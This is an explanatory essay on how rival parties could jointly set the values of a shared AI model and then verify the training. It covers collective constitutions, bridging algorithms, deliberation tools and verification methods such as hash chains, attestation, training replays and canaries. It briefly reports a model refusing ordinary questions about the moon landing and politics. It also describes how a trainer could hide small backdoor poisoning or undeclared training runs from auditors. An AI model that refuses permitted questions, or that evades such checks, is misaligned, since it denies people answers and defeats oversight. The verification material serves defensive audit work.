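Constitutional AI is a method of training a model to prefer answers that follow a written list of principles, called its constitution. The developer usually writes the list. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues asked 1,002 American adults to write one instead. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never heard of generative AI.

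The participants used Polis, a website on which people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates and any statements they judged nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

To choose among these, Polis sorted the participants by how they had voted, which produced two opinion groups. Each statement then received a score:

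score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

The researchers kept statements that scored at least 0.723. If 95 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other agreed with a statement, it scored 0.38 and failed, however large the first group was. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85 per cent in each to pass. If A, B and C used the same threshold with three groups, a statement with equal support in all three would need about 90 per cent in each.

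*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The multiplication lets either group block a statement, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. The software finds the groups from the votes, so it might never identify a small minority, such as C's displaced families, as a separate group.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on a constitution written by the public and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's emphasized objectivity and access for disabled people more. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions in a standard test and did about equally well in mathematics and language. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. But on political opinion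 questions, the public's model more often declined to answer.

That last result matters for A and C, who could both vote for "be impartial" and still disagree about which name for the territory is impartial. The experiment left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Its subject was also easier, since most participants agreed on most statements.

### Drafting a text for both sides

A and C might make more progress by working on the actual wording of an answer. Google DeepMind built a system for this kind of task and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five. A group discussed a question such as whether to lower the voting age, in these steps:

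1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them.
3. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and shows the group the leading statements.
4. The members rank these, and each writes a criticism of the winner.
5. The system drafts revised statements, and the members rank those too.

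The rule that combines the rankings prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote. Otherwise, C's preferred wording could lose merely because C had submitted it in four versions.

Members preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56 per cent of the time. The mediators had training and a financial incentive but were not professionals. Agreement within groups also rose, by about eight points on average. Tessler and colleagues measured it as the gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not rise among people who only read and rated each other's opinions.

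The first drafts gave minority opinions 29 per cent of the weight, in line with the minority's average share of members. After the criticisms, the figure rose to 36 per cent. C therefore has good reason to insist on the revision stage and on equal numbers of delegates from each side. C may not need the machine, because groups also seemed to converge when the human mediator's statement won. Collecting private opinions and working from a shared draft may explain much of the effect.

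*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the critic Volpe, who argues that a system designed to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself did not want deliberation steered towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it fairly records their disagreement. That is probably the most A and C could hope for. They might both approve a paragraph that gives each claim and the reasons for it, without either accepting the other's claim.

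### Rewarding approval from habitual opponents

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets users write corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's corrections. The company, then called Twitter, originally chose notes by majority. In March 2022 it began to require approval from people with different points of view, an approach known as bridging (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*).

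The system works out who usually disagrees from the ratings alone. It predicts the rating that user u will give to note n, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful, with the formula

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings and i_u is how generously the user rates. f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a line representing the main disagreement. If both are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and the predicted rating rises. i_n is the approval that remains after the formula accounts for people favouring their own side, and the system publishes notes with a high i_n.

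Suppose raters from A are at +1 on the line and raters from C at −1, and set μ and i_u to zero. One answer uses only A's name for the territory, so A's raters give it 1 and C's give it 0. The formula fits these ratings if i_n and f_n are both 0.5. Another answer uses both names and gets 0.8 from everyone, so its i_n is 0.8 and its f_n is zero. If nine in ten raters come from A, the first answer has the higher average, 0.9, but the second wins because its i_n is higher. The real system also pulls its estimates towards zero, so its numbers would differ from these.

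This protects a minority from being outvoted, but most notes never appear. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analysed 2.33 million notes and found large differences between subjects.

| Subject of the note | Share published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| All notes | 10.9% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

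Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) reach a similar result in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*. Around the 2024 American presidential election, X published 6.9 per cent of notes about the election and 14.7 per cent of all notes. A post can attract several notes, so the share of posts with a published note can differ from these figures. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites a finding that 91 per cent of posts with at least one proposed note never had one published.

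The figure for Ukraine probably shouldn't encourage A and C. Most notes concern the United States, so most of the people who had to agree about Ukraine were neither Ukrainian nor Russian.

Some notes may go unpublished because the threshold is too strict. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) proposes publishing a note if the evidence from its raters is stronger than it was for notes that X has published. On past data, this rule added 35,945 notes. A separate sample of raters judged them about as good as the notes that X's rule would have published but the new rule would not.

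X's formula places all disagreement on one line, but Andreou and Sirivianos found a second division, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes with many ratings and little left-right disagreement, the share published fell from 71.5 to 11.7 per cent as disagreement along the second line grew. Adding that line to the formula would not be enough to get the notes that divide raters along it published, because their i_n is low either way, but it would show that raters at one end found them helpful. A system that checked only for the divide between A and C could also miss one between C's ministry and C's families. If few of the raters came from the families, it might approve an answer that the families reject.

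C would also need enough raters. Notes in Greek receive a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X publishes fewer of them. After adjusting for the number of ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos found that Greek notes did about as well as the rest. The contributors could pay a fixed panel of raters in each language, which would also make it harder for A to enrol thousands of false raters.

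### Ratings from several countries

A panel like that needs careful recruitment. PRISM, a 2024 data set, recorded how 1,500 people from 75 countries rated language models' answers, along with details about the raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the larger Community Alignment data set, which covers Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States.

Such collections help developers see which preferences differ between countries, but a country's raters may not resemble its voters. In the Italian part of Community Alignment, about 9 per cent of raters placed themselves on the right and 27 per cent on the left, although right-wing parties won Italy's 2022 election. C could likewise supply 500 fluent speakers of its language and still leave out the people who care most about the territory.

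Both data sets record preferences but don't specify how a developer should combine them. A, B and C should label every rating with the contributor it came from. If they train on the mixed ratings, the model can give the majority's view in nearly all its answers. With labels, they can require each answer to win approval in each group.

### A trial between Israelis and Palestinians

The closest test of these methods in a conflict ran from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza, with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, 2025). The organisers treated Palestinian citizens of Israel as a third side, because many might not identify fully with either of the other two.

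Each side first met separately to discuss its values and its "red lines", the things it would not do or would not accept from others. The Israeli Jews went first because their side had more power. The organisers then showed each group's results to the others, and found that the other side had often already ruled out what a group feared most. For instance, Palestinians would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli participants had listed talk of deporting Palestinians among their red lines.

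About 120 people then joined a combined dialogue in Hebrew, Arabic and English. The organisers ranked participants' statements partly by the lowest level of agreement on any side, so a statement with 95, 90 and 40 per cent support scored 40. They also used the Community Notes formula. A language model condensed the best statements into a short list, keeping the participants' own phrases where it could. Reviewers from every side checked the list, and the participants voted on it without further use of AI.

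The final vote gave the three sides equal influence, whatever their numbers. Five demands to world leaders, including an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages, each won at least 90 per cent agreement on every side. Five messages to people in the region won at least 84 per cent. The lowest figure was for a substantive political statement, a call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements.

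This is evidence that bridging can work during a war, but the group was unusual. The participants worked in peacebuilding and had volunteered for the process. Konya and colleagues published only selected results, partly to prevent malicious use, so readers can't tell how many topics produced no agreement. They also warn that bridging tends to favour vague statements. None of the ten published statements specifies a border or assigns blame for a particular event.

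Other conflict projects have used similar tools. The United Nations has run more than 60 dialogues on the same online platform, in places such as Libya and Yemen. The University of Birmingham's *A new kind of peacemaker* also mentions dialogues in Afghanistan that used bridging and language models. Gathering opinions for a mediator is easier than agreeing on a text that schools will use.

### Three options and no winner

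Even a fair vote may produce no clear winner. Suppose A, B and C have one vote each and rank three options for the question about the territory.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Vary with the user | Refuse | Give both positions |
| B | Refuse | Give both positions | Vary with the user |
| C | Give both positions | Vary with the user | Refuse |

A would rather the model refuse to answer than present C's claim in A's classrooms. B wants to stay out of the dispute, and C most wants its claim heard in A. When they vote on two options at a time, A and C choose varying the answer over refusing, A and B choose refusing over giving both positions, and B and C choose giving both positions over varying the answer. Each option loses to another, which is called a majority cycle.

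The chair can then choose the result by setting the order of the votes, because whichever option is held back until last will win. If the first vote is between refusing and giving both positions, refusing wins, then loses to varying the answer. If the first vote is between varying the answer and refusing, varying the answer wins, then loses to giving both positions.

No voting rule can fully solve this problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet four modest conditions at once: it produces a consistent order for any set of rankings, respects unanimous preferences, orders any two options based only on how voters rank those two, and gives no single voter complete control.

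The problem also arises with real data. Konya and colleagues scored the five demands to world leaders in three ways. The demand to recognise both sides' trauma came second under instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the statement with the fewest first places, but last under a system that gave 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. The ceasefire demand came first under both, but fourth when demands were ranked by their lowest level of agreement on any side. The order mattered little here because all five demands had wide support, but with A and C it could decide which answer the model gives.

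Someone also has to choose the options before anyone votes. Huang and colleagues wrote the opening statements and decided which ones were irrelevant, and Tessler and colleagues selected questions that were unlikely to provoke offensive comments. A, B and C should agree on the voting rule and the order of votes before they know what the options are. Each should also have the right to add an option. Otherwise, A could keep "give both positions" off the ballot without having to vote against it.

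### When the parties dispute facts or guilt

All these procedures test an answer by whether people approve of it, which makes more sense for values than for facts. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta describes a false claim that one candidate had received none of 24,000 votes. Users wrote fifty notes to correct it, and X published none of them because the raters could not agree on facts that anyone could check. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts either, so an ill-informed group can end up with an ill-informed statement.

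Firmly held positions may not move at all. Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. They found some evidence that opinions moved in a common direction on five of nine questions, including those on prisons and asylum, but no change on Brexit, seven years after the referendum. Opinions may be even harder to shift among groups that have fought a war.

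Questions of guilt are even harder to settle, because a rule that requires every side's approval lets each side suppress evidence of its own crimes. If a court found that A's soldiers had burned a village, A's raters could reject every answer that mentioned it. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, had related concerns in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026). It advised Meta not to introduce community notes in countries with a crisis or a protracted conflict, because it feared that armed groups or governments would manipulate the ratings and that insecurity would keep some people from taking part.

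A, B and C could reduce the problem by separating facts from positions. A panel of outside historians could rule on what the evidence shows, and the contributors would have no vote. Each side would write a short statement of its position, and the others could challenge its facts but not its argument. The bridging vote would cover only the wording that joins the two statements. If that vote failed, the model would give the panel's findings and the two statements without any joining text. C would benefit most, since its families' account would no longer need A's approval, but A would be guaranteed that its claim appeared in its own words.

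The Israeli and Palestinian trial suggests a useful rule for the statements. Israeli participants proposed that nobody should justify the attack of 7 October 2023, but others worried that this would prevent anyone from explaining it. They agreed that it was acceptable to analyse the attack's causes but not to call it morally right. A and C could adopt the same rule for the expulsion of the families. A could then explain why its army acted, but the model would not call the action right.

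Agreement among delegates may still change nothing. *Deliberative Technologies in Youth, Peace & Security* (Slachmuijlder, 2026) reviews 18 months of experiments by peacebuilders and describes an "uptake gap" that remained even when the tools worked. If A's education ministry has no part in the talks, it may refuse to use a model that gives C's position. The contributors should therefore bring in the ministries that will use the model before drafting starts.

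## How can contributors check that their terms were kept?

Suppose the custodian reports that it trained the shared model exactly as A, B and C agreed. C would want evidence that the training used the agreed data and no forbidden data, that it served no forbidden purpose, that nobody kept a copy, and that the model now in schools is the one the inspectors examined.

The custodian can fairly easily show that it used a document by pointing to the training step in which the document appeared. To show that it did not use C's interviews, it has to account for every step and rule out an undisclosed second training run. Proving that nobody kept a copy is harder still, because the proof has to cover every disk the files could have reached, including disks C doesn't know about.

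A hash, a short string that a program computes from a file, is usually enough to check that the released model is the one that was inspected. Inspectors can publish the hash of the weights they examined, and anyone with a copy of the released weights can compute its hash and compare the two. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. This doesn't work when the custodian runs the model as a service and keeps the weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, point out that a provider may quietly serve a smaller or more heavily rounded model than the one it advertises. Some systems can now attach a cryptographic proof to an answer to show that the promised model produced it. The largest on Xia and colleagues' list handles a model with 31 billion weights, at 53 words or parts of words per second. C would still have to inspect the operator's standing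 instructions separately, because a hash of the weights doesn't cover them.

### Logs and audit rights

An access log records who opened which files, what programs they ran and what they took out. It requires little more than storage and an auditor's time. But it covers only what happens inside the system, so an investigator tracing a leak beyond it may have to rely, as UK Biobank did, on people's accounts of what happened that nobody can verify.

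C can at least stop the custodian from rewriting the log afterwards. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training log in which each entry contains the step number, the documents used, some test results and a fingerprint of the updated weights. A program then links the entries:

h_t = H(h_{t−1}, entry_t)

H is a hash function, h_{t−1} is the previous step's hash and h_t is the new one. If the custodian later removed C's interviews from the entry for step 500, the hashes for that step and every later step would change. Contributors who receive the newest hash every evening would notice.

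The chain doesn't prove that any step happened as described. A custodian that omits C's interviews when it first writes the entry will still produce a consistent log. Audit rights therefore need to cover the machines, the original files and the staff.

### Joint inspection

A and C each want to inspect the other's archive without opening their own. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, suggests using a program instead of a human inspector. Human inspectors remember what they see, whereas both sides can read a program in full before it runs. He describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the parties inspected the code and then ran it on private data from several organisations. A and C could use the same approach to count the documents in each archive that mention the disputed territory, and see only the totals.

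Such demonstrations depend on technologies like confidential computing, which Harack considers good enough for commercial models. He thinks relying on it might be foolhardy if a state as capable as the United States or China tried hard to break in. A may be less capable than either state, but it has a stronger motive to read C's interviews than most attackers have.

For more sensitive material, he proposes a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains how inspectors could use one. The trainer hands over a full record of the run, and the inspectors repeat parts of it to see whether they get the same weights. They can check practically everything about a run this way, including its data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* adds devices that record the traffic between the trainer's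 computers. The trainer commits to its records before anyone knows which ones will be picked, and the inspectors examine a random sample on machines with no outside connection.

This is expensive because it requires a building, guards and enough chips to repeat the work, but it is feasible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that, even under pessimistic assumptions, states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology.

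Joint inspection can miss computers that nobody declares. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which proposes recording all of a cluster's traffic, does not cover them. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* offers a way to show that a data centre is not secretly training a frontier model, but the training C needs to detect is much smaller and so much easier to hide. A could use a few chips in an office to fine-tune an existing model on 5,000 stolen interviews.

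C may be able to prevent a forbidden training run on the custodian's machines instead of proving later that it took place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes schemes in which training starts only after every required party has approved it with a cryptographic signature.

### Attestation

A chip's attestation is a signed statement identifying the program the chip ran. If the program also reports the hashes of the data it read and the weights it produced, the attestation connects the released model to the agreed archive. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a system called Laminator, in which hardware signs statements about a model's properties, such as its accuracy. Combined with certificates from trusted outsiders, these statements can also support conclusions about the training data's origin. The system adds little computation.

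Attestation also comes closest to showing that nobody kept a usable copy. If C releases the key to its encrypted archive only to an attested program that exports nothing except weights, the custodian can copy the files but cannot read them.

As with any confidential computing, C must trust the program's reviewers and the chip maker. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang see this reliance on a few firms as a liability between rival states. They expect chips designed for verification to take six to ten years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one such design, FlexHEG, which puts a second processor beside the AI chip in a sealed case. The second processor records hashes of the training data and wipes its secrets if someone opens the case. By accounting for all the AI chip's work, it could also show that certain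 operations did not take place, though only on that chip.

### Replaying parts of the training

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define a proof-of-training-data as a procedure for a trainer to convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. The trainer hands over the data, the code and copies of the weights saved during training, called checkpoints. Repeating the whole run would take the verifier as much compute as the original, so Choi et al. look for signs of dishonesty that take less compute to check.

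They found that a model briefly overfits to the documents it has just seen. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they measure this as

M(d, W) = average error on held-out documents − error on d

If the trainer claims to have used C's court judgments between checkpoints 9 and 10, M for those judgments should jump at checkpoint 10. If it doesn't, the trainer probably skipped them. In tests on GPT-2, a small language model, this method could tell honest training from a run that had skipped 5 per cent of the documents in each stretch.

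Choi and colleagues also stop the trainer from inventing a different data set after training. They compute the order of the documents from the hashes of all of them, so changing one letter in any document would reshuffle the order, and the checkpoints would no longer match the training run the trainer claims.

The new tests add about 1.3 per cent to the computation needed for training if the verifier samples 1 per cent of the data. Repeating suspicious stretches of training takes additional computation. The largest model tested had one billion weights.

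Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the overfitting test cannot find documents that the trainer never declared, because the verifier doesn't know which ones to test. Large additions leave an unusual jump in the weights, which the verifier can investigate by repeating that stretch of training. They also acknowledge that small additions can go undetected, so the method would not reliably catch a backdoor made from 250 documents. The verifier also has to see the data and the weights, so A's staff cannot verify anything trained on C's interviews.

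The software described in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) gives contributors a partial check. It runs beside the training and records a fingerprint of the weights and hashes of the documents at every update. It signs these records in a chain and repeats a random 1 per cent of the updates to check them. In the main tests on multiple chips, with models of 100 million to two billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The software detected omissions and undeclared additions, and attempts to alter the finished model without changing its fingerprint failed.

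A verifier who has only the finished model and its certificate can check whether a particular text was in the training data. C could therefore confirm, without reading A's documents, that its interviews were absent. But the check relies on hashes of the text, so a translated or reworded interview would probably go undetected.

The verifier is also more likely to repeat a poisoned update if a cheat's documents are spread across many updates. If A's 250 poisoned documents fell in 250 different updates, and the verifier repeated each update with a probability of 1 per cent, the chance of repeating at least one of them would be 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if they all fell in a single update. Liu and Sharma's attacks were spread evenly, which is the easier case for the verifier. The contributors could fix the order of the documents at random, as Choi and colleagues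 do, so that a cheat cannot bunch its documents together.

Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge the recorder, which runs on the trainer's own machine with its workings deliberately scrambled. This assumption may be good enough for the public leaderboard of research models they built, but a state with skilled engineers would be harder to stop.

An auditor can also repeat the entire training run. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) deals with the main technical obstacle: different chips round numbers slightly differently, so repeated runs can give different results even when nobody has cheated. A full audit can take slightly longer than the training itself. In one test, training took 11 seconds and the audit took 13.5. The contributors might reasonably accept that for a small model trained only on the most sensitive data.

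### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer show that a computation followed stated rules without revealing the data or the weights. The trainer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes both without disclosing them. It then produces a proof, which anyone can check, that training on the committed data gave the committed weights. The contributors have to trust the cryptography and make sure that the rules describe what they agreed to, but they don't have to trust a chip maker or an inspector.

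The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof. *zkDL* (2023) presented the first such proof for deep learning, and took under a second per update for a network of ten million weights. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached 13 billion weights, the most so far, by proving only a limited kind of training, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one step takes two to four minutes on a data-centre chip, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At four minutes per step, proving 10,000 steps would take about four weeks, compared with about 40 minutes for the training.

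Proving an entire pretraining run is still only a plan. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose combining commitments with recordings of network traffic and proving random samples of the work. In June 2026 they estimated a usable prototype was about 36 months away and would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training. They list thirteen unsolved problems, and their design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models such as FlexOlmo.

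Proofs for smaller jobs could be useful much sooner. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the proof fails if the trainer uses a document outside the agreed list or exceeds a quota. Each step takes 17 to 31 seconds. A, B and C could make their cap on each contributor's share of text about the territory one of those quotas. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the trainer proves that the committed data produced the weights, and auditors can later query the data without seeing them.

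*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the computation needed to prove the training. The trainer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some test documents, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The proof shows what the model can do but not which data trained it. The auditor could treat the model's score on one document as a sign of memorisation, but the trainer sees every test document, so C should never choose an interview.

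These proofs cover only declared training runs. Even a perfect proof that the shared model contains no interviews would not stop A from training another model on them elsewhere.

### Questioning the finished model

If C suspects that someone else's model was trained on its data, the model's behaviour may be the only evidence. Membership inference looks for signs that a model predicts a text better than it would have without training on it. Most documents affect a model too little for the usual methods to detect reliably, and *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that these methods barely beat guessing in most settings.

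Better methods of detecting membership help somewhat. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many comparison models and could detect membership in models with up to one billion weights. In practical settings their score stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that even a strong attack would be poor evidence. To accuse A convincingly, C has to show that its test would rarely flag a model trained without C's documents. C therefore needs to know how A's model would have behaved without them, and it cannot retrain A's model to find out.

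C might compare its documents with newer ones that A could not have used, but newer documents discuss different events. Dataset inference instead tests many documents together against versions the owner held back, such as unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that a final version differs from a draft, and that publishing it affects other text. A model that had never trained on the Harry Potter books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to an invented name, because so much on the web is about him. Similarly, a model could have learned the contents of C's published histories from A's newspapers. C's interviews suit this test better, provided nobody has published or quoted them.

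Testing many documents together produces a much stronger signal. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, concluded that membership inference works on language models only when many documents are tested together. The best evidence comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens (words and parts of words) of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from Ai2. They made 7,814 pairs of similar documents and tossed a coin to decide which document in each pair to add to the training and which to hold back. Ai2's original run, which was otherwise the same, showed how the model behaved without the added documents.

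Even with that ideal comparison, the main test detected only 3.8 per cent of documents the model had seen once, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of documents it had not seen. Detection rates for single documents rose above half only after the model had seen them four to eight times. But testing 13 pairs together was enough to detect the training 80 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. About 89 per cent of the average effect remained after the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

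The number of pairs needed depends on the comparison model. Banaei and colleagues needed 14 pairs with a model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the version saved just before the final stage. Without a comparison model, the methods they tried performed close to chance.

C could prepare for such a test before it shares any data. It could match 174 interviews into 87 pairs and toss a coin to decide which interview in each pair to withhold, keeping back less than 2 per cent of its archive. The coin tosses would also address much of Zhang and colleagues' objection, because only chance would decide which interviews in the pairs C shares. If A secretly trained the shared model further on a stolen copy, the earlier shared model would be a natural comparison. If A built a new model from scratch, C would probably have nothing suitable to compare it with. C might also need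 more pairs than these figures suggest, because the experiment used one fairly small model and mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and online questions.

### The canary test

Canaries give C a test with a false alarm rate it can calculate exactly, without any comparison model.

1. C writes 1,000 random strings of the same length.
2. It picks one by lot and gives B a sealed record of the full list and the choice.
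3. It adds the chosen string to its data and keeps the other 999 out of circulation.
4. After training, a tester measures how likely the model finds each string and ranks all 1,000.

If the model wasn't trained on the chosen string, that string is as likely to rank first as any of the other 999, so it would rank first by chance once in 1,000 tests. More generally, its chance of ranking in the top k of n strings is at most k/n, or 1 in 100 for the top ten of 1,000. If C ran two independent tests, the probability of both chosen strings ranking first by chance would be one in a million.

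Without the sealed record, C could run the test, see which string came first and claim to have planted that one. C also has to report every test it runs, because if it tested 50 innocent models, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.999^50, or nearly 5 per cent.

C could give each data user a copy with a different canary string. If the string from the copy that went to A's university later ranked first in a company's model, C would know which copy had leaked, though not who had leaked it. In the shared model, a positive result would reassure C, because it would show that the custodian used at least some of C's data.

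A negative result proves much less. The custodian's quality filter may have removed the string as junk and kept the rest of the document. A thief may have found the string and deleted it. The model may also have seen it too few times to memorize it, or mostly forgotten it in later training.

Suppose a canary that was in the training data comes first in the test only 30 per cent of the time. If C thought there was a 50 per cent chance that A had used its data, a failed test should lower C's estimate only to about 41 per cent. Repeating the canary makes it easier to detect in the model, but also easier for a filter or a thief to find. Scattering several different canaries through the archive might work better.

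Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. An owner can subtly favour certain words throughout its text, leaving a statistical watermark that a model may pick up. That might suit newspapers, but C could hardly alter the words of people describing how they fled. An owner can also get the model to reproduce a long passage, which is convincing evidence, but by then the model has already revealed the interview.

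### What the law makes developers publish

Public disclosure laws could help C decide which models to test. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from July 2025. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* describes the template. The duty took effect in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, and fines can reach 3 per cent of turnover.

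The template covers the types and amounts of data and its sources, such as public data sets, licensed private data, scraped websites and users' own data. CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data* notes that the template requires a narrative rather than technical detail, to protect trade secrets. The law firm Slaughter and May adds that providers can disclose less about licensed data. A pool with signed terms would probably count as licensed, so the law would require less detail about the data that A, B and C would most want to trace.

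California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems that the state's residents can use. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their data sets that covers twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) says the topics include the sources, the dates of collection and whether the data contain personal information or copyrighted material.

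xAI sued to block the law, partly on free-speech grounds. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports the ruling). xAI has appealed, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected the appeal court's opinion later in the year.

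Neither law gives a contributor enough detail to check that its terms were kept. A developer could truthfully write "licensed oral history collections" without revealing whose interviews it used, how many, or whether C had approved the purpose. The laws also don't cover a model that A's ministries use only domestically. The laws could still help in a dispute, since a developer whose summary omitted any such collection would have to explain why C's canary ranked first in its model.

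A, B and C could require much fuller disclosure from their own custodian. For every version of the model, the custodian could give them the hash of each document used to train it, and each contributor could compare the list with its own archive. C should add a secret random string to each interview before hashing it, because otherwise anyone who already had the text could confirm that it was on the list.

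The contributors would need a combination of methods, because some terms leave much better evidence than others.

| Term | Strongest check | Cheaper evidence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training used the agreed data | Signed record of every update, with random replays | Document hashes; canaries | A few skipped documents fall in updates that nobody replays |
| It left out forbidden data | The same record, or a zero-knowledge proof for a small training job | Paired documents or canaries in a suspect model; public summaries | Someone rewords the text, or trains on an undeclared computer |
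| People used the data and model only for agreed purposes | Every contributor must sign before a training run, and the model stays with the custodian | Access logs and audits | An approved user hides the real purpose |
| Nobody kept a copy | The key goes only to an attested program | Deletion audits; a different canary for each data user | The chip leaks its secrets, or a copy stays unused and leaves no trace |
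| The released model is the one inspected | Hash of the weights, or a proof with each answer if the model is a service | Repeating the inspectors' test questions | The operator changes the standing instructions |
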